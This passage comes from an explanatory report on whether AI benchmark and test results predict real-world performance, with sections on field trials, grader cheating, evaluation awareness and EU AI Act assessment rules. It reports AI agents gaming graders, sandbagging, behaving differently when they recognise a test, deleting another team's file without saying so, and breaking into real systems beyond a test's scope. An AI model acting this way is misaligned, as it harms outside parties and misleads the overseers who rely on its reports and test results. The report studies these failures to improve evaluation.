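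Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. A shop would need only about 160 simulated conversations and 160 real ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 77.8% and 63.6%. To have the same chance of detecting a five-point gap, it would need about 1,160 of each.

Both studies paid people to pursue an invented customer's goals. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of them to the person, often because the person misunderstood the task or completed only part of it. Real customers follow no script and spend their own money, so a shop can learn how well its agent handles them only from its own conversations with customers.

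### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if it passes automated tests, but in an open-source project, maintainers decide whether to merge a fix into the project. In March, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

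The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of issues and the maintainers would merge its patches for 24% of issues, the adjusted acceptance rate is 24% / 0.68, or 35%, and the gap falls from 36 points to 25. In the real data, the adjustment reduced the average gap from 35 points to 24.

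METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty in the adjustment itself. With only 47 human patches, the 95% interval around the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the 24% in the example could adjust to anything from 30% to 44%. The benchmark would still overstate acceptance anywhere in that range, but the size of the overstatement is much less certain than it appears from the result.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others for breaking unrelated code or failing to solve the problem. The benchmark score rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but the share of patches that maintainers would accept barely changed because many of the newly passing patches had poor code quality. METR also found signs that acceptance was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this result depended on which models METR included.

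METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have solved many of the style problems.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) tried to build the maintainers' standard into the test. It has 303 repair tasks from 75 Python projects. Each task includes an extra requirement drawn from a real code review, with separate tests for that requirement. Across four models, 644 repairs passed the ordinary tests, but 221 of them (34%) broke the extra requirement. Maintainers' objections are therefore partly testable once they are written down, and a model can violate such a requirement even when told about it.

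Records of live projects have the advantage of not being staged. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) compared 1,130 changes by agents with 1,130 by people, all submitted by June 2026 and intended to make software run faster or use fewer resources. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of the people's changes needed one, for example, about 15% of the agents' would.

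These comparisons are observational. Agents and people may take on different kinds of work, and maintainers may treat a change differently if they know an agent wrote it. Testing a benchmark's predictions directly would require comparing each agent's score with its own merge rate, which these figures don't do.

### Whether developers work faster

A company that buys a coding agent usually wants its developers to get more done, and a merge rate doesn't measure that. METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers chose their own tasks and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). At that time, the leading models could resolve roughly 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, so a buyer might well have expected AI to save a lot of time.

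METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because the design depends on people's willingness to work without AI. Some developers declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most, and the true time saving was probably larger than the estimate. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 may have made this worse. Some developers also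 worked on something else while an agent ran, so the hours they recorded for a task were hard to interpret.

Surveys and transcript analysis are cheaper than trials but have their own faults. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, so these self-reports may be far off. METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its own staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

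METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving everyone a model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. The design can quickly measure the difference between two models but not the gain over having no model, and the pilot used only one task.

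*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise in proportion. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. A coding benchmark measures the patch but not the time a colleague spends checking it.

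The most recent models have closed some of these gaps, but probably not all. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its own capabilities index. The tasks and the standard come from one organisation, so results may differ elsewhere. Still, the study shows that leading a general ranking does not guarantee acceptable work in a particular job.

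### Patients using a chatbot

Medicine has one of the clearest contrasts between a model's performance alone and its performance with users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants read one of ten medical scenarios, then decided what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

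When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

Much of the loss happened in the conversation, where people left out details the model needed and did not always recognise or act on a correct suggestion. Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The models were from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details. A higher exam score would be weak evidence of that, because exam questions already contain all the details.

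In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its MAI-DxO system, which works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases from a medical journal, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right on 80% and the physicians on 47%.

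This is a harder test than an exam because the system has to decide which information to collect. It is a fair comparison for the narrow question of who reaches the right diagnosis from the same simulated case. But simulated cases leave out the step that went wrong in the British trial, where a worried person has to describe symptoms and understand the reply. They also can't show whether patients recover sooner, whether the extra tests do harm, or whether a doctor who works with the system would notice its mistakes. A certifier could use the result to support a claim about diagnosing written cases, but would need a clinical trial to support one about treating patients.

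### Novices in a laboratory

Governments want to know whether models help untrained people do potentially dangerous biological work. Question-based tests suggest a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). As in the medical trial, the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

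The laboratory results were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of practical tasks between June and August 2025. Of those with access to models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those with only the internet.

So few people finished that the main result can't rule out a substantial effect. The group with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.6, which is compatible with a moderate hindrance, no effect or a large benefit. The two trials used different outcomes and models, so their ratios are not directly comparable,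 but the fourfold gain on questions clearly did not carry over in full to practical work.

A question-based test that exaggerates the danger may delay a harmless product, but an inconclusive laboratory trial could make a dangerous one look safe. A certifier should therefore not treat "no significant difference" in a trial of this size as evidence that a model gives no help, particularly if the model is newer than those in the trial.

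### When expert approval is also a proxy

Maintainers' reviews and customers' ratings are closer to real use than automated grading, but they are still stand-ins for what people want, such as software that works for years. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, checked one such stand-in against a later outcome. They asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. Trained observers had already rated the same lessons from video, and the data included estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year, adjusted for their earlier results and other differences.

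For each pair of lessons, Hardy and Kim checked whether a model ranked them in the same order as the experts did, and whether that order matched the pupils' learning gains. Models that agreed more with the experts did not agree more with the gains, and in many cases they agreed less. The models' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled the experts'. Combining several models' ratings made them match the gains less well, presumably because the models share many of their errors.

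Estimates of learning gains are noisy, and a model reading part of a transcript has less information than an observer watching a video, so close agreement is unlikely. But noise alone would weaken the relationship rather than reverse it. Given this finding, any certificate that relies on comparing a model grader with experts also needs evidence that the experts' ratings predict the outcome, because a high kappa would establish only that the grader can replace the experts.

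### Driving on public roads

Driverless cars have by far the largest record of results in use. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). These data come from real roads, so the result doesn't depend on how realistic a simulator is. They are far more useful for measuring injuries than deaths, because deaths are much rarer.

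The comparison still depends on which human drivers the company chose as the baseline, because crash rates differ between cities and kinds of road. A record this long also combines many versions of the software. It is strong evidence that the service as a whole has injured fewer people than human drivers would have, but weaker evidence about the safety of Waymo's latest version.

On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026, but its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that the company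 had issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

The good crash record and the suspension are compatible because a car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count, and closures are too rare to have much effect on an average over 270 million miles. Regulators could limit the restriction to freeways because the service has distinct conditions of use. A certificate for another kind of AI system could allow the same response. For example, the refund shop might suspend its agent's gift returns after a serious mistake and let it continue handling ordinary returns.

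### Slow, costly and soon out of date

Field studies take so long that the systems have often changed before the results appear. The medical trial that used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, appeared in 2026, as did the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models. Researchers have to recruit people, pay them and wait for outcomes, whereas an AI developer can rerun a benchmark on a new model within days. METR expects trials of software developers to become even more expensive as models improve, because the comparison group will have to do more work by hand.

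Few evaluations of AI agents combine technical measurements with human-centred assessment. Caban cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% of the evaluations measured technical performance, 30% included a human-centred assessment and 15% did both.

| Use | Main evidence | Systems tested | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | People playing customers (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | Customers with their own money at stake |
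| Fixing software | Maintainers' reviews (METR) | Models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Patches revised after feedback |
| Developers' speed | Randomised trial (METR) | Tools from late 2025 | People willing to work without AI |
| Medical advice | Randomised trial (Bean and colleagues) | Models from 2024 | Real patients and current models |
| Laboratory work | Randomised trial | Models from mid-2025 | Enough people who finish |
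| Rating teachers | Pupils' learning gains (Hardy and Kim) | 16 language models | Tests outside primary mathematics |
| Driving | Crash records (Waymo) | Service up to June 2026 | Enough miles to compare deaths |

None of these studies covers honesty, resistance to manipulation or a tendency to evade human control. Honesty is hard to observe in use because a customer who believes a false answer has no reason to report it. Nobody could responsibly run a trial that waits for the most dangerous behavior to cause harm. For all three, a certifier has to rely on test results without knowing how well they predict behavior in use.

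For ordinary products, the cheapest field study uses the product's own records. Singapore AISI recommends monitoring systems after release and using pre-release tests to decide when to reassess them. The refund shop already stores every conversation and payment. Each month, it can check a random sample for refunds made without confirmation and compare that rate with the rate in testing, so the comparison always reflects the agent it is currently running.

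## Testers' reports: models that respond to the test itself

A refund agent can do worse with customers than in testing even when the test requests are realistic and the grader is accurate. Its model may have learned the test answers in training, which testers call contamination. The agent may cheat by satisfying the grader in a way the task doesn't allow. Or it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. These errors depend on the model, so a suite that measured last year's models well may be inaccurate for this year's.

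### Answers from the training data

Suppose an agent can complete 60% of new refund tasks, but its training data contained the answers to a fifth of the test items and it always passes those. Its expected score is

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68

Contamination normally raises a score, as it does here. More runs narrow the error bar around 0.68 but don't remove the bias, because the agent remembers the same answers each time. On equally difficult items written after its training ended, the agent would score about 0.60, and the difference between the two scores is an estimate of the bias.

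As another check, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it tries to solve it. If it can, it has very probably seen the task, though a model that can't may still have learned from a paraphrase.

Tests of conduct have a less obvious version of the problem, since a developer can train a model on situations that resemble the test without using any of its items. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model's conduct matches what its developers intend, but adds that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

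An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, treats this separately from contaminated training data because it can happen even with test items newer than the model. CAISI searched its old test records and found three cases of GPT-5 solving a hacking puzzle from the Cybench benchmark by finding a published solution. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a later version of the software that contained the fix. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed.

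### Passing without doing the task

Loopholes in graders do more damage when agents look for them. In one CVE-Bench task, an agent has to take a server offline by exploiting a known flaw. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the grader passed the attempt. CAISI also found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that satisfied the tests but clearly would not have fixed the problem. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common.

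A later study of newer models found far more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the rate to 26.1%. Repeating the tasks many times would have made the 41.5% estimate more precise but would not have removed the error caused by cheating. The lower figure may be too low, because a model that copied an answer might have been able to work it out. The models' ability probably lies between the two figures.

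Cheating has also disrupted METR's estimates of "time horizon", the length of task that an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to OpenAI, the estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but could not produce a figure.

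Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the new instructions. Asking models about their behaviour afterwards is also unreliable. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis attempted to cheat on hacking tasks, and that when questioned, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The institute saw no clear trend with capability, and thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

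### Gray Swan's cheating rates

If cheating varies this much between models, a buyer might want to measure it directly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

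GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%, Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. Gray Swan repeated each scenario five times, or roughly 125 runs per model, so 0.8% is about one failure. With one failure in 125 runs, the true rate could be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The test easily separates the best models from the worst, but it can't reliably rank the ones near the top.

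More runs would fix that, but they wouldn't show how far the rates apply to other work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on another cheating benchmark, which is still in development. The two models tie in Gray Swan's test. Both results may be correct for their own scenarios. These scenarios tempt agents on purpose, so a shop can't read 4.1% as the share of refunds that an agent will fake. A tester also can't correct another benchmark's score by subtracting 4.1% from it.

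According to Faisal, Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

### When the model recognises the test

Recognising a test doesn't distort the measurement if the model behaves the same way regardless. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Until recently, telling a model that it was being tested seemed to make little difference to how often it cheated. In one scenario designed to tempt the agent, peralice began the instructions with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. This was a quick experiment with one blatant cue, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

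The likely bias is towards better conduct. Suppose the refund agent recognises a share r of test conversations and never issues an unconfirmed refund in those, but otherwise behaves as it does with customers. If f is its failure rate in the shop, its expected failure rate in the test is

(1 − r) × f

The 2,995 clean conversations from the earlier example limit this product to 0.1%, so the limit on f is 0.1% / (1 − r). If the agent recognises 43% of the tests, the limit is about 0.18%. At 90% it is 1%, and if the agent recognises every test, the clean record gives no limit. Longer tests lower the limit only if the tester has some idea of r, which can't be estimated from the number of clean runs.

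Ability scores can move the other way, because a model might deliberately do badly if it expects a high score to have unwelcome consequences, which testers call sandbagging. Apollo, an evaluation organisation, tested GPT-5.5 for this by suggesting to the model that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But Apollo found signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. The high scores are reassuring, but it is unclear whether the model would also have answered honestly in a situation it took to be real.

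A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse than usual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

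This complicates Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment (conduct its developers did not intend) as low, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But Anthropic's investigations also found that the 5.2 models were the most aware of their situation among its recent models, and it acknowledges that awareness of tests affects its confidence in their safety, as cheema notes.

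To measure models' awareness of being tested, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a particular choice the model made. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

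cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of what the awareness did to the model's behavior, in either direction or size. Without one, nobody can tell how far the model's conduct in the audit would carry over to real use. The 43% can't serve as a correction factor, because it includes choices that may have had nothing to do with safety.

### Secret items and fresh ones

Keeping test items secret is the most direct protection against contamination. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme to do this, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can volunteer their models for testing on data they never see. Researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST tests leading models on them in return. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text,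 in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST warned against assuming that results on so few datasets predict performance in every real use, and said that publishing a result does not mean the government approves the product.

Keeping a benchmark secret makes its faulty items harder to find. Auditors discovered the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench by reading them, so a secret benchmark needs auditors whom both the tester and the developers trust. Secrecy also does not stop agents from exploiting the grader or recognising the test.

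Fresh items protect against published answers as well as memorised ones, but they take work to write, and a new set may be easier or harder than the last. To compare this year's agent with last year's, a tester has to run both on the new set or reuse some items and risk leaking them. The refund shop can get fresh items more easily than most testers, because its customers send it new requests every day.

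### Reading what the agent did

The surest way to find cheating is to read the transcripts, which record what the agent did in each run. The AI Security Institute reviews them by hand for all its published capability tests, and to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. It also uses a language model to search for attempts. The institute checked this monitor against examples that people had found, but it may still miss some attempts, so the published rates of attempted cheating are lower bounds. These checks delay results, and the institute worries that faster releases will leave outside testers too little time for them.

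Reading the refund shop's 2,995 conversations at five minutes each would take a person about 250 hours. Developers have far more to read. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins like those described above and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from other runs in which the model also had internet access, and these contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts with simple filters and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filters flagged. This larger search found nothing else as serious.

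Readers can't rely on the agent's own account either. peralice at first suspected that the grader was wrongly accusing Fable 5.2 of cheating, because the model's explanations sounded honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the explanations didn't match those in the model's code.

The tester also has to decide beforehand how to count runs that involved cheating. If an agent passes 40 of 100 runs, 15 of them by cheating, it scores 25% if the tester counts those 15 as failures and 29% if the tester excludes them. For a certificate, counting them as failures makes more sense, since the shop's customers would not get their refunds in those runs.

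### Realistic tests and their victims

A more realistic test is harder for a model to recognise as a test. To check whether recognition still affects behaviour, a tester can run the same scenarios with and without a statement that they are a test, as peralice did. A large difference in behaviour shows that the model is sensitive to being tested, but a small one is less informative, because a model that had already recognised the scenario as a test would behave the same way in both versions.

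Realistic tests can harm people outside the test. In a hacking test of Mythos 5, the AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives internet access by default. Blocking access also stops agents from looking up answers, but it makes the test less realistic for agents that normally use the web.

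A refund test can be realistic at much lower risk. The shop could mix conversations about dummy orders into the agent's ordinary traffic, keep the software and instructions the same, and cancel any payments before they leave the bank.

### What METR saw of Anthropic's evidence

Outside testers can apply these remedies only if the developer gives them enough access. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it had ten business days of access and could see the model's reasoning. It also had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, so its assessment depended mostly on what Anthropic had told it.

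METR's October review had a narrower basis. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

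Readers can reasonably accept the conclusion here while doubting the evidence, because a model can cause a catastrophe only if it is both willing and able to. If the model isn't able, the conclusion holds even when nobody knows whether it is willing. Similarly, a shop whose payment software rejects anything over $100 can be sure it won't pay out $10,000, even if it doesn't know whether its agent is honest.

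But this argument gets weaker as models become more capable. It also relies on ability tests, which a model could fail on purpose. Anthropic lists both problems among the limitations of its report, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. A certificate based on a model's limited ability would have to lapse when the developer released a stronger model.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

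METR had much more access for its November review of the same report's section on AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic gave it extensive private data, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them doesn't show what extra access would have changed in October.

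The access testers need includes the model's written reasoning and enough computing power to bring out its full ability. The AI Security Institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it couldn't see their full reasoning. In another of the institute's hacking tests, a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget, as OpenAI notes. A tester with only the smaller budget will underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

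## Laws, standards and assessment rules: what evidence they require today

METR could examine Anthropic's evidence because Anthropic chose to share it. A law can force a company to test its system and show the results, but lawmakers have to decide which results count. They could require a minimum number of test items, a check of the grader, or evidence that scores predict how the system performs in use. So far they have mostly required companies to test and left them to judge whether the test is good enough.

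### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest testing duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or marking exams. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The refund agent fits neither group, so the shop needs no conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a product meets its legal requirements. If the shop bought software to screen job applicants, its supplier would need one.

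Under Article 9 of the Act, that company (the "provider") must test the software before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, and must keep test logs and signed test reports in its technical file.

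Fixing the threshold in advance is a safeguard, but the provider chooses the threshold. Article 15 also covers the reliability of the system but does not require the test to be reliable. If the screening software classifies 90 of 100 test applicants correctly, the provider can declare an accuracy of 90%, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. If it classified 9,000 of 10,000 correctly, the interval would be just over one percentage point wide, but the declared accuracy would still be 90%.

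Article 9 allows testing in real-world conditions before sale but doesn't require it. The provider must monitor performance after sale, so it may not learn how well its test predicted performance until the software is already rejecting people.

The type of system determines who assesses it and when the duty starts:

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
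| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit and exams | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. It can examine the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can demand access to the model. For AI in regulated products, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, applies these powers and adds an assessment of the provider's quality management. It also lets the European Commission relax particular duties, including those on accuracy, where the law covering the product protects people at least as well.

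The supplier of the hiring software, by contrast, checks its own quality management and technical file, then signs a declaration that the software complies. The software needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or a change of purpose. Replacing the model inside the software would probably qualify, but the supplier decides that too, at least at first. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products.

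### The missing standard on accuracy

Technical standards were supposed to explain what "appropriate" accuracy means. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards in several areas, including accuracy and robustness. A standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal is called a harmonised standard. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirement.

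The harmonised standards for the EU AI Act are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then aimed for the end of 2026 and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. By October 2026, one harmonised standard had come out, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the two bodies adopted it in July.

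EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. The standard on accuracy and robustness, which would matter most to a tester, is still a draft. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site on standards, lists it as prEN 18229-2. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its publication date.

The EU changed the law's timetable as a result. The original dates for high-risk systems were August 2026 and August 2027. According to a recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal title of the Omnibus, delays in standards and in national arrangements for conformity assessment made the burden on companies heavier than lawmakers had expected.

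Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time. The extra time will help if the accuracy standard specifies how many cases a test needs and who has to check the answer key, because providers will then know what to do and buyers will know what a declared accuracy of 90% means. A standard that only requires providers to choose suitable metrics and document them will leave providers no better off than they are now.

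### What the code of practice asks of evaluations

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the refund agent. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk", must evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. They can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply.

The code comes much closer than the high-risk rules to setting requirements for the test itself. An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. A result has internal validity if it is correct for the test conditions, and not the product of a small sample, leaked answers or a faulty setup. It has external validity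 if it is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. It is reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A test can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Some CVE-Bench results came from searching a log for the word "SLEEP". Anyone could reproduce them, but they lacked internal validity because an agent could pass without attacking anything. A well-run biology quiz can have internal validity and still be a poor guide to what novices achieve in a laboratory.

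Developers still decide how much evidence is enough and how much risk they will accept. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the developer's model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Following the code doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

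### A certified company with an unreliable agent

EN 18286, the one finished standard, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 both cover only an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews it uses to run its work. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones.

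To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company has a policy on AI, assesses its risks, sets criteria for testing and acts on what it finds. Suppose the refund shop's written procedure requires 300 test conversations before each release and allows up to six unconfirmed refunds. The shop runs the test, records five and has a manager approve the release. The auditor finds that the management system works as described, but the agent pays without confirmation in about one conversation in 60, while the invented certificate at the start allowed fewer than one in a thousand.

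A product certifier would specify which version of the agent it was assessing, the requirement and the test, then take responsibility for deciding whether the agent passed. Product certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17065, a different international standard from the one for management system certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

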